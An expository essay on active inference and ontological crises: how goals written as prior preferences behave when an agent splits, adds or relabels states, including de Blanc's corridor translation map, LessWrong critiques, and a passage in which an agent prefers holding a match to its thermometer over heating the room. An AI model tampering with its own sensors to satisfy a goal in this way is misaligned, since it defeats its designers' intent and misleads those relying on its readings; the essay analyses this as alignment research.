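# What happens to goals written as prior probabilities when an agent revises its model of the world

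## Goals as prior probabilities, and the problem of a changing model

Active inference is a theory of how an agent perceives, learns and acts. It grew out of neuroscience in the mid-2000s, largely through the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and has since spread into machine learning and robotics. Its central claim is that all three are forms of probabilistic inference under one model of the world, which the agent keeps revising. The theory represents goals in the same mathematical form as expectations, as a probability distribution that makes the outcomes the agent seeks likely, and has no separate term for reward.

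If an agent's goal is about conditions that its model posits, a better model may no longer include them. Peter de Blanc named this situation an ontological crisis in 2011. An ontology is the set of states and entities that a model uses to describe the world. De Blanc was writing about agents with utility functions, but an agent whose goals are probabilities over the contents of its own model seems at least as vulnerable to this problem.

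### A small agent

The example here is a room with a heater and a mediocre thermometer. The room and its numbers are invented, but the mathematics is standard, and van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025) set it out in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*.

The room is either warm or cold. These are the hidden states, written s, because the agent never observes them and has to infer them. What reaches the agent is an outcome, written o: a thermometer reading, either high or low. The likelihood, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state. In a warm room the thermometer reads high 90% of the time, and in a cold room 20% of the time. The transitions, B, give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. If the agent heats a cold room, the room is warm at the next step with probability 0.8. If it waits, a cold room stays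 cold. Add a starting belief about the state, and A and B make up a generative model, a joint probability distribution over states and outcomes. ("Belief" in this literature means a probability distribution and nothing more psychological than that.)

Then comes the prior preference, C. Let it give probability 0.8 to a high reading and 0.2 to a low one. As a forecast this would be silly, since the agent knows that the room is cold. C works as a target, and the agent ranks its actions by how close they would bring it to that target and how much uncertainty they would leave. The score is the expected free energy, G, and lower is better:

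G(a) = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σₒ Q(o|a) · ln[ Q(o|a) / C(o) ]

ambiguity = Σₛ Q(s|a) · H[P(o|s)]

Q(s|a) is the agent's belief about the next state if it takes action a, and Q(o|a) is the distribution of readings it would then expect. Risk is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. H is entropy, the uncertainty about the reading that remains when the state is known. With natural logarithms, it is 0.325 for the warm room and 0.500 for the cold one, where the thermometer is less reliable.

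Suppose the agent is sure the room is cold. If it heats, it expects a high reading with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, which is close to the target of 0.8. If it waits, that probability is 0.20.

| Action | Chance of a warm room | Chance of a high reading | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.005 | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.72 |
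| Wait | 0 | 0.20 | 0.832 | 0.500 | 1.332 | 0.28 |

The last column turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^(−G) for each action by the sum of e^(−G) over all actions. The agent heats about 72% of the time, or always in some versions, which take the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. If the designer sharpens C to 0.99 and 0.01, the 72% rises to 94%. The numbers in C set which outcome the agent prefers and how strongly.

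The designer could also have written C over the hidden states, with 0.8 for "warm" and 0.2 for "cold", and the agent would still favour heating. Or the designer could have named a hidden state as the agent's intended endpoint. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) treats this as the mark of intentional behaviour. The choice makes little difference in a world with two states and a model that never changes.

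### Why a goal takes the form of a probability

Active inference started from living things. An animal has to keep its temperature, oxygen and glucose within narrow bounds, and an animal that succeeds spends nearly all its time within them. A probability distribution describes this well. In active inference, the distribution also guides behaviour. The animal's model gives high probability to the conditions in which it survives, and the animal acts to make the model come true. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes a preference as "something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards".

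Writing goals as prior probabilities lets a single principle, reducing surprise, cover both perception and action. The surprise of an outcome is −ln P(o), the negative log of the probability that the model gives it. Perception reduces surprise by fitting beliefs to the data (strictly, it lowers an upper bound on surprise, the variational free energy), and action reduces it by changing what data arrive. This appeals to engineers, who normally use quite different methods for perception, planning and control. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) makes that case for robots, though without benchmark comparisons. However, an agent that only avoided surprise could settle in a dark, empty room where nothing unexpected ever happens. Because of this dark room objection, the designer must put preferences into the model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan,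 Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) points out that goal-seeking does not follow from minimising free energy alone.

Readers who know decision theory or reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to collect reward) will want to know where the utility went. It is in the logarithm. The same G can be rearranged as

G(a) = −Σₒ Q(o|a) · ln C(o) − information gain

where information gain is the amount by which the agent expects the next outcome to change its belief about the state. The sum is an expected utility with ln C(o) as the utility of outcome o. For the heating agent a high reading is worth ln 0.8 = −0.22 and a low one ln 0.2 = −1.61. Heating has an expected utility of −0.56 and waiting −1.33. Heating also yields 0.19 of information, because the agent does not know in advance whether it will work, while waiting yields none. Both actions come out with the same G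 as in the table.

A designer can also convert rewards into a prior. If each outcome o has reward r, setting C(o) proportional to e^r makes the log of the prior equal to the reward, up to a constant. A goal written as a prior can therefore express the same preferences as an ordinary utility function.

Writing goals as prior probabilities puts them on the same scale as information. In an example from van Oostrum and colleagues, an agent stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm. They give reward, no reward and loss the weights 3, 2 and 1, so the utilities, which are the natural logarithms of the weights, are 1.10, 0.69 and 0. Visiting the cue tells the agent which of two equally likely arms holds the reward, and that information is worth ln 2, or 0.69. By this arithmetic on their numbers, learning where the reward is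 has exactly the same value as the difference between no reward and a loss.

Authors disagree about whether the goal is part of the world model. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), the preferences come from the world model itself, and the theory has no built-in reward function, although log probabilities can be read as rewards. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference distribution separate from the generative model and assume that the agent simply has it. Torresan and colleagues go further, holding that writing down a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. The disagreement matters less here than it seems to, because on every account C is a table with one entry for each state or outcome, and somebody or something has to supply the entries. Storing the table outside the world model protects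 its numbers from being overwritten, but its rows can still lose their meaning when the model changes.

### Three ways in which a model can change

An agent that revises its model may be changing any of three parts. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues write a model as a triple of the current values of the hidden states, the parameters, and the structure, meaning which hidden variables exist and which of them influence which. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues add that these change at different speeds, with beliefs about states changing fastest and structure slowest.

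Beliefs about states change with every reading. After heating, the agent assigns a probability of 0.80 to the room being warm. If the thermometer then reads high, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.72 / 0.76, or about 0.95. The agent has learned more about whether it has met its goal, but the goal has not changed.

Parameters change as the agent gains experience. The agent counts how often each reading occurs in each state (technically, these counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution). Suppose the 0.9 in its likelihood comes from ten readings in a warm room, nine of them high. If only five of the next ten warm-room readings are high, the total becomes 14 out of 20 and the entry falls to 0.7. Such changes can alter which action is best. If they go far enough, they can even leave the label "warm" attached to a condition that the designer would not have called warm. But the model still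 has two states and two readings, so every entry of C still applies to something.

Changing the model's structure, however, can leave a preference over states undefined. Suppose the agent predicts the room better once it splits "warm" into "heated" and "sunlit", because warmth from the sun disappears at dusk. The likelihood gains a column, and each transition table gains a row and a column. The agent's preference gave 0.8 to "warm" and 0.2 to "cold", but the states are now "heated", "sunlit" and "cold". The agent could give "heated" and "sunlit" 0.4 each, or give each 0.8 and then rescale all three probabilities. Bayes' rule doesn't settle the choice, because it tells the agent how to revise probabilities in light of data, and no data bear on this. A preference over thermometer readings avoids the problem for now, because there are still only two possible readings.

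Of the three, only structural change alters what an agent can have preferences about. Active inference researchers also want their agents to make this kind of change. They have one procedure for adding states when the gain in accuracy justifies the extra complexity, and another for pruning or merging them when it does not. De Vries envisions robots that adjust their model's structure while running, as the relevant entities and relations around them change.

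The obvious safeguard is to fix the goal's prior probabilities, which stops learning from changing them but does not clearly help if a revision of the model removes the variable they apply to. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, for example, describe an agent born with fundamental preferences, such as a body temperature around 37°C, and give those priors infinite precision so that no experience can shift them.

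### The ontological crisis

The split room is a mild case, since heated and sunlit rooms are obviously both warm. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a harder one. An agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on the temperature, and therefore on how atoms move. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and certainly not basic ones. Its new ontology may not refer to atoms at all, so it is unclear how the agent should work out whether a given state of the world is good.

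The agent's new model is better than the old one and may predict every thermometer in the region more accurately. But the revision broke the chain of definitions that linked the state of the world to its value. Until the agent repairs that chain, it cannot plan, because it has no way to score the results of its actions.

De Blanc briefly dismisses the option of forbidding the agent to change its ontology, because such an agent would not be very powerful. He discusses at greater length the option of defining the goal over percepts, since the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn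 to manipulate. The heating agent, for example, could get high readings by holding a match to the thermometer. De Blanc instead proposes computing a map that translates states of the new ontology into states of the old, and he presents this as a way to open the discussion.

His paper does not discuss active inference, so applying the problem there goes a step beyond it, but his models closely match those used in active inference. They have hidden states, one transition matrix for each action (B in active inference) and one matrix that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state (A in both). His utility function over hidden states corresponds, through the logarithm, to a prior preference over those states, and his percept-based goal to a prior preference over outcomes.

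People go through something similar. The discussion forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives based on the old view of life have become obsolete or even nonsensical. People do rebuild their preferences after such a loss, which suggests that a crisis like this need not leave an agent without goals. It is harder to tell whether the rebuilt goals are the old ones expressed in new terms, and in a machine, a change in goals might go unnoticed until it had done some damage.

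### What could count as evidence

The atoms example is a thought experiment showing that a goal can lose its definition while the agent's beliefs improve. This refutes the claim that goals carry over automatically, but it doesn't show how often the loss occurs or whether it would be severe in a model that changes a little at a time. A worked calculation on a small model shows exactly what happens to the preference and to G when a state appears or disappears. The result holds for those equations, and other versions of expected free energy may behave differently. Theorems cover every model that meets their assumptions, though the models that agents actually learn may not meet them.

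Simulations show what a particular agent did in one small world. In *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared*, Sajid, Ball and Friston (2019) let agents learn their outcome preferences from experience, and found that they could learn to seek either holes or Frisbees. This is good evidence that agents that learn their preferences can end up with ones no designer chose, but it is not evidence about a fixed preference in a model whose states are changing.

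Philosophical arguments bear on whether the theory can describe changing goals and whether an agent ought to keep its goals. *Active Inference and Psychology of Goals* argues that active inference cannot account for the growth of goals because its generative model is closed. The strength of this argument depends on whether a model that can add states to itself still counts as closed.

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that gives an agent a goal, lets it restructure its model, and then measures whether it still brings about the same condition in the world. Searches for such an experiment, including a search of arXiv for papers since June 2025, found none, though they may have missed one. In the closest recent work, Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares under four different kinds of preference distribution. The nine states were fixed, and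 the agents learned only the transitions. Agents with a firm goal for every step all reached the corner from the eighth episode onwards, but they learned less about how the grid worked than agents with only a final goal. So the form of a preference affects the model that an agent learns. The experiment was not designed to detect whether changes in the model affect the preference.

The agent in *Supervised structure learning* (2023) learns its structure, but its preferences "also have to be learned", so there is no earlier goal whose survival one could check. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues combine structure learning with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. They propose agents that infer other agents' world models, including the preferences in them. Their proposal is a conceptual roadmap, and they say that agents that can represent others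 with different generative models do not yet exist.

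## A constructed example: the corridor that turns out longer

De Blanc's 2011 paper contains a worked example small enough to check by hand. An agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four places. It then learns that the corridor has five and has to work out what its goal now refers to. De Blanc's method gives the answer most people would give, but the corridor is an easy case, and changing the goal slightly makes the method look less reliable.

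### Two models of one corridor

De Blanc considers only what he calls finite state models, which have the same form as the A and B of a discrete active inference agent (he writes T for B). At each step, the model takes in a motor symbol (the agent's action), moves to a hidden state and outputs a sensor symbol (what the agent perceives). A model with n states, m motor symbols and s sensor symbols consists of m transition matrices, each n × n, and one s × n output matrix.

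The A and B matrices in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), for example, have the same dimensions. One difference is that Da Costa, Parr and colleagues require every probability in A and B to be above zero, while the corridor's matrices are mostly zeros. Replacing those zeros with very small positive numbers would meet the requirement.

The lists of motor and sensor symbols stay fixed, because de Blanc treats them as features of the agent's body. The method depends on this assumption because the states of the old and new models have no labels in common, so the models can be matched only through their shared actions and sensor readings.

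In the corridor the agent can move left or right, and if it pushes against an end it stays where it is. Its sensors tell it whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. With the places numbered from the left, these are the matrices for moving right and for the sensor readings:

```
Old model, four places

B0 (right)       A0
0 0 0 0          1 0 0 0     left end
1 0 0 0          0 1 1 0     neither end
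0 1 0 0          0 0 0 1     right end
0 0 1 1

New model, five places

B1 (right)       A1
0 0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0 0   left end
1 0 0 0 0        0 1 1 1 0   neither end
0 1 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 1   right end
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 1 1
```

Each column stands for the agent's current place. The first column of B0, for example, has its 1 in the second row, because a step right from place 1 leads to place 2. The matrix for moving left is B0 rotated by 180 degrees.

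The agent's utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. De Blanc thinks it most plausible that the agent should still go to the right end after it learns about the fifth place. At a stretch, he would accept stopping one step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. He finds any other answer counterintuitive.

### What the translation map has to do

The method searches for a stochastic map, φ, that sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by averaging the old utilities over that distribution. For the corridor, φ is a 4 × 5 matrix.

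De Blanc sets three requirements for the map φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic (identical except for the names of their states), φ should match each state to its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do so. The third requirement is the one that matters in practice, and de Blanc supports it by arguing that both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. This is reasonable for the two corridors but less obviously so in general. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues remark that the hidden states of an active inference agent may or may not exist in the external world, so two models could predict the same readings well and have little else in common.

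De Blanc makes "nearly isomorphic" precise by asking how well each model can simulate the other. The map φ translates a place in the five-place corridor into the old model, which then predicts the result of a step right. A second map, which he calls φ⁻¹ though it need not be a true inverse, translates that prediction back. The translated prediction should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings.

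Computer scientists call the exact version of this idea bisimulation. In *AI in a vat* (2025), two states of a world model are equivalent if they give the same output probabilities under every action and the same probabilities of moving into each class of equivalent states. States that pass this test can be merged without loss. The three middle places of the new corridor fail it. They produce the same reading, but a step left from place 2 reaches the left end, while a step left from place 3 does not. No map can therefore squeeze five places into four exactly, and de Blanc looks for the map with the smallest error:

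mismatch = Σₓ D(B₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹B₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(B₀ˣ ‖ φB₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums run over the actions x. D takes two matrices, treats each pair of corresponding columns as probability distributions, and adds up their Kullback–Leibler divergences. The model's own matrix comes first, as the truth, and the simulated one second, as the approximation. (The paper prints an extra map in each of the two A terms, which makes their dimensions incompatible. The formula above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

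### The map he found

De Blanc minimised the mismatch by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search ended in several different local optima, points from which no small change helps. The best result of ten runs had this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
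| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor maps to the corresponding end of the old one, and each place next to an end maps to the corresponding place in the old corridor. The new middle place splits almost evenly between the two old middle places. The right end of the new corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as de Blanc wanted.

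The even split follows from his matrices. A step left from the new middle place must lead to new place 2. In the simulation, only old place 2 translates back to new place 2, and a step left arrives there only from old place 3. So the new middle place needs some weight on old place 3, and by the same reasoning about a step right, it needs some on old place 2. If either weight were zero, the simulation would give zero probability to something that really happens, and the divergence would be infinite. Equal weights keep the divergence lowest. The 0.503 is therefore the weight that makes the simulation work as well as it can, and it doesn't mean the agent is about 50% confident that the new middle place is "really" old place 2.

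The companion map φ⁻¹ sends the old ends to the new ends, and spreads each old middle place over its obvious counterpart and the new middle place:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, whichever model it starts in. Multiplying his matrices supports this for states that start in the old model, where places 2 and 3 return to themselves with probabilities of 0.851 and 0.855. (The paper prints a 0.137 in this product that should be 0.001.) He overstates the recovery for states that start in the new model. The new middle place returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as place 2 (0.360) or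 place 4 (0.355).

The corridor is symmetrical but this φ⁻¹ is not, which suggests that the search stopped a little early. By the formula above, de Blanc's two maps have a mismatch of about 6.88. A symmetrical pair lowers it to 6.79. In that pair, the split in φ is exactly even, and φ⁻¹ sends each old middle place to its counterpart with probability 0.71 and to the new middle place with probability 0.29. The difference does not affect this goal, because both versions of φ send the right end to the right end.

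### Goals in the middle of the corridor

The right end is a convenient place to put the goal because no other position gives the same sensor reading. Any map that sent the new right end entirely to some other old position would predict the wrong reading there and incur an infinite penalty. The readings alone therefore nearly determine where the goal goes in the new model. An agent whose goal was to see the right-end reading, the kind of goal over percepts that de Blanc rejects, would have walked to the same spot under either model. So the example gives no reason to prefer the map to the simpler approach of defining the goal over percepts.

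The middle places share a reading, and there the transitions have to do the work. De Blanc does not try such goals, but his φ is enough to calculate what would happen to them:

| Goal in the old corridor | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Either middle place | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
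| Further right is better (1, 2, 3, 4) | 1 | 2 | 2.494 | 3 | 4 |

(The 0.999 should be 1; de Blanc rounded the entries of φ.)

Suppose the goal was place 3. In the old corridor, that was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new corridor, those descriptions pick out places 4 and 3 respectively, and the map favours place 4. That may be what the designer wanted, but if the designer chose place 3 because a charging point stands two steps from the left wall, the agent now prefers the place next to the charger. The old utility function doesn't distinguish these two cases, so this is hardly a flaw in the map. Still, the method gives a single confident answer even though the designer never specified which description mattered.

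The half credit for the new middle place also changes what the agent does. The corridor has no action for standing still, so an agent can only stay put by pushing against an end. Under the old model, an agent that wanted place 3 could be there at most every second step, and did not care whether it stepped left or right in between. Under the translated utility, moving back and forth between places 4 and 3 earns an average of 0.748 per step, while moving between places 4 and 5 earns 0.5, so the agent now prefers to spend the alternate steps at place 3. That preference came from a number that the search chose to make one corridor imitate the other, not from anyone's decision about what the agent should want.

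A designer who wanted the agent well away from both ends would have given both old middle places a utility of 1. The map then gives all three new middle places the same utility. This keeps the agent off the ends, but gives it no reason to prefer the centre of the longer corridor, which is further from the nearest end than any place in the old one.

The method also cannot reliably translate some goals, even in principle. Two old states may be interchangeable, so that swapping them leaves every matrix unchanged. For example, one might be a room with an original painting and the other a room with a flawless copy. Swapping these states in φ and φ⁻¹ also leaves the mismatch unchanged, so for any best map there is an equally good one with the rooms swapped. If the two maps differ, a goal of being with the original goes to different new states depending on which map the search finds. This follows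 from the requirement that labels should not matter.

### How far one easy case goes

The corridor example shows that a procedure using only the matrices, with no human to explain what "right end" means, can carry a goal from one model to another and give the result people think it should. So not every change of ontology needs a person to reinterpret the goal.

The corridor example gives very little evidence of how often the procedure would succeed. De Blanc built the case himself and judged the result by intuition, which works because a reader can picture both corridors at once. Nobody can do that for two models with thousands of learned states. He also does not run the method on his own example of an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes ontological crises as cases in which the objects we value turn out not to be part of better models of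 the world. The corridor barely fits that description, because its right end exists in both models. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that writers have treated a wide range of problems as one, though the problems differ in difficulty and need different methods. One of its categories is changes of granularity, in which a model becomes finer or coarser. Adding one place to a corridor is close to the mildest change of this kind, so success there is weak evidence about harder problems.

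De Blanc acknowledges most of these problems. He calls the method ad hoc and says that it applies only to one class of ontologies and is not computationally tractable for large ones. The two corridor maps have 40 entries between them. For models with 1,000 and 1,001 states they would have about two million, and each evaluation of the mismatch would have to multiply matrices of that size for every action. Local optima are more worrying for anyone who cares about the goal, because two agents with identical models and goals could end up with different utilities if their searches started from different random numbers.

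In practice de Blanc would expect the programmer to describe a whole family of possible ontologies in advance, write the utility function for one of them, and have the method translate it to all the others before anyone switches the agent on. This would suit an agent that chooses among models its designers have already listed. An active inference agent that adds states as it goes would have to run the translation again after each addition, and small errors could build up. The paper does not consider repeated translation. It leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, when states are continuous, and how to find maps efficiently between large structured ontologies. New sensors look especially awkward, because they would remove part of the common ground on which the whole comparison rests. (He also floats the idea of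 a single model with utilities for only some of its states.)

### Objections on LessWrong

jimrandomh (2011) linked to the paper on LessWrong under the title *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, and two critical comments followed. One called the search for specific algorithms doomed or at least highly premature, because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. The charging point is a small instance of what the commenter had in mind, since no algorithm can recover an intention that nobody wrote down. But the corridor also shows that one can make some progress on the easy cases without solving the philosophy first.

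The other comment asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. De Blanc specifies the order but does not defend it. In the corridor, only the order he chose is usable. Every move there has only one possible result, so with the order reversed, the divergence would be infinite whenever the simulation gave any probability to a wrong place. Since no exact map exists, every map would score infinity and the search could not rank them. This is a reason for the order, but not for choosing this divergence over symmetric measures that stay finite. The paper does not compare any of those.

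Thomas Colthurst (2013) wrote the most detailed reply, which he reposted on LessWrong in 2018 as *Thoughts on "Ontological Crises"*. He has what he calls a small quibble and a big one. The small quibble is that the agent should not need to construct the map, because evidence strong enough to change a scientist's ontology will usually suggest how the old terms relate to the new. For example, special relativity limited relative velocities, previously unlimited, to the speed of light, and also explained how to combine them.

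This seems to me a bigger quibble than Colthurst makes it.

If the agent learned of the fifth place by recounting its steps after a miscount, the old right end is plainly the new right end. If it learned of the fifth place because builders knocked through the right-hand wall, the old right end is now place 4. De Blanc's method gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the two models, not how the agent got from one to the other.

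The main quibble concerns utilities that come in degrees. Colthurst imagines a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, where each position's utility is its number. The agent then discovers that the line actually has a hundred positions, ten for each old one. If the map sends each new position x to the old position it falls within, the translated utility stays flat within each group of ten and jumps by 1 between groups. Colthurst thinks the agent wants a utility that rises smoothly, such as x/10.

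Colthurst proposes "Bayesian anti-aliasing", named after the technique for smoothing jagged edges in digital images. The designer supplies a prior over utility functions. This prior expresses what Colthurst calls meta-preferences, for instance that utility functions should be smooth, symmetrical or simple to compute. The agent then picks the most probable function for which the new states within each old state have an average utility equal to the old state's utility. Colthurst's own utility function, x/10, misses this condition by a constant 0.45, which doesn't affect the agent's preferences.

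In the only comment under his post, a reader replies that de Blanc's map is stochastic, so the new utility is an average over old states and can change gradually if the probabilities do. The corridor example partly supports this. When the old utilities are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new ones are 1, 2, 2.494, 3 and 4. The utility rises in two steps of about 0.5 in the middle of the corridor, where a rigid map would have produced a flat stretch and a jump. An even slope would have risen by 0.75 at each step. The comment shows that the method can smooth a utility, but not that the map with the least mismatch will do so on Colthurst's longer line, and nobody in the exchange tested that case.

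Averaging also cannot help with another of Colthurst's examples. A designer makes a robot risk-averse about a resource X, so that it prefers a guaranteed amount of X to an even chance of twice as much. The robot later discovers a resource Y that was missing from its old model. Colthurst points out that nothing in the original utility function makes the robot cautious about Y, and that there is no predetermined right answer to how cautious it should be. The designer has to supply a meta-preference that covers Y or accept that the robot may behave unexpectedly.

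## Formal analysis: what breaks depends on where the goal is written

De Blanc needed a translation map for the corridor only because he wrote the agent's goal over hidden states. In active inference, a designer can also write the goal over outcomes, or name one or more hidden states as the agent's intended endpoint. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) combines a prior over desired states and a prior over desired observations in one planning model.

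These forms fail in different ways when the hidden states change. The heated-room calculations below do not come from any paper, but apply published equations to the same invented numbers as before. A warm room gives a high reading 90% of the time and a cold room 20% of the time, and the agent wants a high reading with probability 0.8.

### Goals over outcomes

A preference over thermometer readings survives the splitting of a room state, and the hidden states get their value through it. Each state is worth the average log preference of the readings it produces:

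V(s) = Σₒ P(o|s) · ln C(o)

A warm room is worth 0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = −0.36, and a cold one −1.33. Suppose the agent splits "warm" into "heated" and "sunlit", and the thermometer reads high 95% of the time in a heated room and 85% in a sunlit one. Once the new states have columns in A, the agent can compute their values, −0.29 and −0.43, without translating its goal. If the two states are equally common, their average value is −0.36, the same as the old state's. Colthurst wanted a translated utility function to have this property.

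This form is also practical for designers. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) points out that it requires only "snapshots" of the environment in the right condition. A photograph of a laid table could serve as the goal for a robot waiter that has no concept of a table yet.

The weakness is that V depends on A, which the agent keeps relearning. If the agent learns that the thermometer reads high only 70% of the time in a warm room, the value of a warm room falls to −0.64, and its advantage over a cold room shrinks from 0.97 to 0.69. The advantage disappears at 20% and reverses below that. If somebody swaps the thermometer's wires, an agent that learns about the swap will start to prefer a cold room, even though C has not changed.

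Sometimes the value of a state should change, for example when the agent discovers that a condition it had thought pleasant is not. But the formula handles a discovery about the room and a fault in the thermometer the same way, because both enter it as new numbers in A.

### The objection that a reading is only a proxy

De Blanc objected to goals over percepts, such as AIXI's reward channel, because a signal is only a proxy for what the agent does to the world. He would rather put the information in the utility function itself than in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

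A better model can make this problem worse. Suppose the agent learns that it can hold a lit match to the thermometer, which then reads high every time while the room stays cold. The table compares an agent that wants high readings with one whose preference assigns probability 0.8 to a warm room and 0.2 to a cold one.

| Action | G, goal over readings | Chance of choosing it | G, goal over the room | Chance of choosing it |
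|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 0.365 | 0.39 | 0.360 | 0.68 |
| Hold a match to the thermometer | 0.223 | 0.46 | 1.609 | 0.20 |
| Wait | 1.332 | 0.15 | 2.110 | 0.12 |

For the agent that wants high readings, the match is now the best action, even though heating has a much lower risk (0.005 against 0.223). The match has the higher risk because it makes a high reading certain, which overshoots the target probability of 0.8. But heating leaves the agent unsure what the thermometer will show, while the match removes all doubt. The ambiguity term, which normally steers agents towards reliable information, therefore rewards tampering with the sensor here.

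The agent with a goal over the room mostly heats if its model records the room's temperature and the match as separate variables, because C then still has the right entries. Even this agent would rather hold the match than wait, again because of ambiguity.

Active inference researchers have a reply to objections of this kind, although they usually aim it at reinforcement learning. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) contrasts planning that evaluates beliefs about states with planning that relies on a value function of the states themselves. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) similarly write in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* that the agent acts on its beliefs about future states, and that observations only correct those beliefs. They regard rewards as a property of the environment and preferences as an attribute of the agent's beliefs, so on their view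 the agent is not pursuing a signal.

This is right about perception, but it doesn't answer de Blanc. The agent with the match correctly believes that the room is cold. It holds the match because C scores only readings. Sajid, Ball and Friston concede in *Active inference* that the contrast with reward is in one sense false, since a reward function can be read as a log preference.

In practice, many active inference agents have something very like AIXI's reward channel. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers who take environments from reinforcement learning commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent desires. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) explains that using preferences over observations assumes the agent can infer states accurately from outcomes. Holding a match under the thermometer breaks that assumption, because a high reading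 no longer indicates a warm room.

The reply works better for animals than for designed agents. Murray-Smith and colleagues say that in biological models, the preferred observations are those consistent with the states in which the animal thrives. An animal also has no builder with other purposes in mind, whereas a designer's goal usually lies outside the agent.

### Goals over hidden states

A preference over hidden states is closer to what de Blanc wanted. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) defines a task this way, requiring the states of the world at a chosen time to follow a given distribution. Relearning A doesn't change this preference, but it does affect the ambiguity term and how well the agent can tell which state it is in.

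The cost is that the designer has to know what the states are. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, the approach assumes that the agent knows both the preferred distribution and the model in advance. An agent that revises its states breaks the second half of that assumption. Its risk is now

risk over states = Σₛ Q(s|a) · ln[ Q(s|a) / C(s) ]

and the sum needs an entry in C for every state. After the split, C has no entry for "heated" or "sunlit", so there is no risk to calculate. The designer can choose among several rules for filling the gap, but the tempting default of zero is a bad one. It makes the risk infinite for any action with the slightest chance of leading to a sunlit room, and the agent would avoid sunlight at any cost, though nobody ever objected to it.

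That failure, which can occur when a revision adds a state, depends on which distribution comes first in the divergence. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* proposes swapping the order to put C first, because this takes much less computation. A new state with zero probability under C then adds nothing directly to the score. But if a revision removes a state that C favours, or makes it unreachable, every action scores infinity and the agent cannot rank them.

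A revision that leaves the number of states unchanged is more worrying than one that produces an infinite score or a missing entry, because it is harder to notice. Suppose the agent finds that it predicts its readings better with the two states "sunny" and "overcast" than with "warm" and "cold". C still has two entries that sum to one. The software will give 0.8 to whichever state comes first in the list, and the agent will pursue that state competently. Learned states have positions in a matrix but no names, so the equations would not reveal the substitution.

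### Intended states and inductive planning

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prior. The constraints c apply to outcomes all along the agent's path. The intended state h is a hidden state the agent believes it will end up in, whatever path it takes. The agent plans how to reach h by working backwards from it, a method they call inductive planning.

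In this example, the room has four levels of warmth: freezing, cold, mild and warm. At each step, the heater can warm the room by one level, and waiting leaves the temperature unchanged. The heater also has a boost switch that blows the fuse, after which nothing can warm the room, so "fuse blown" is a fifth state.

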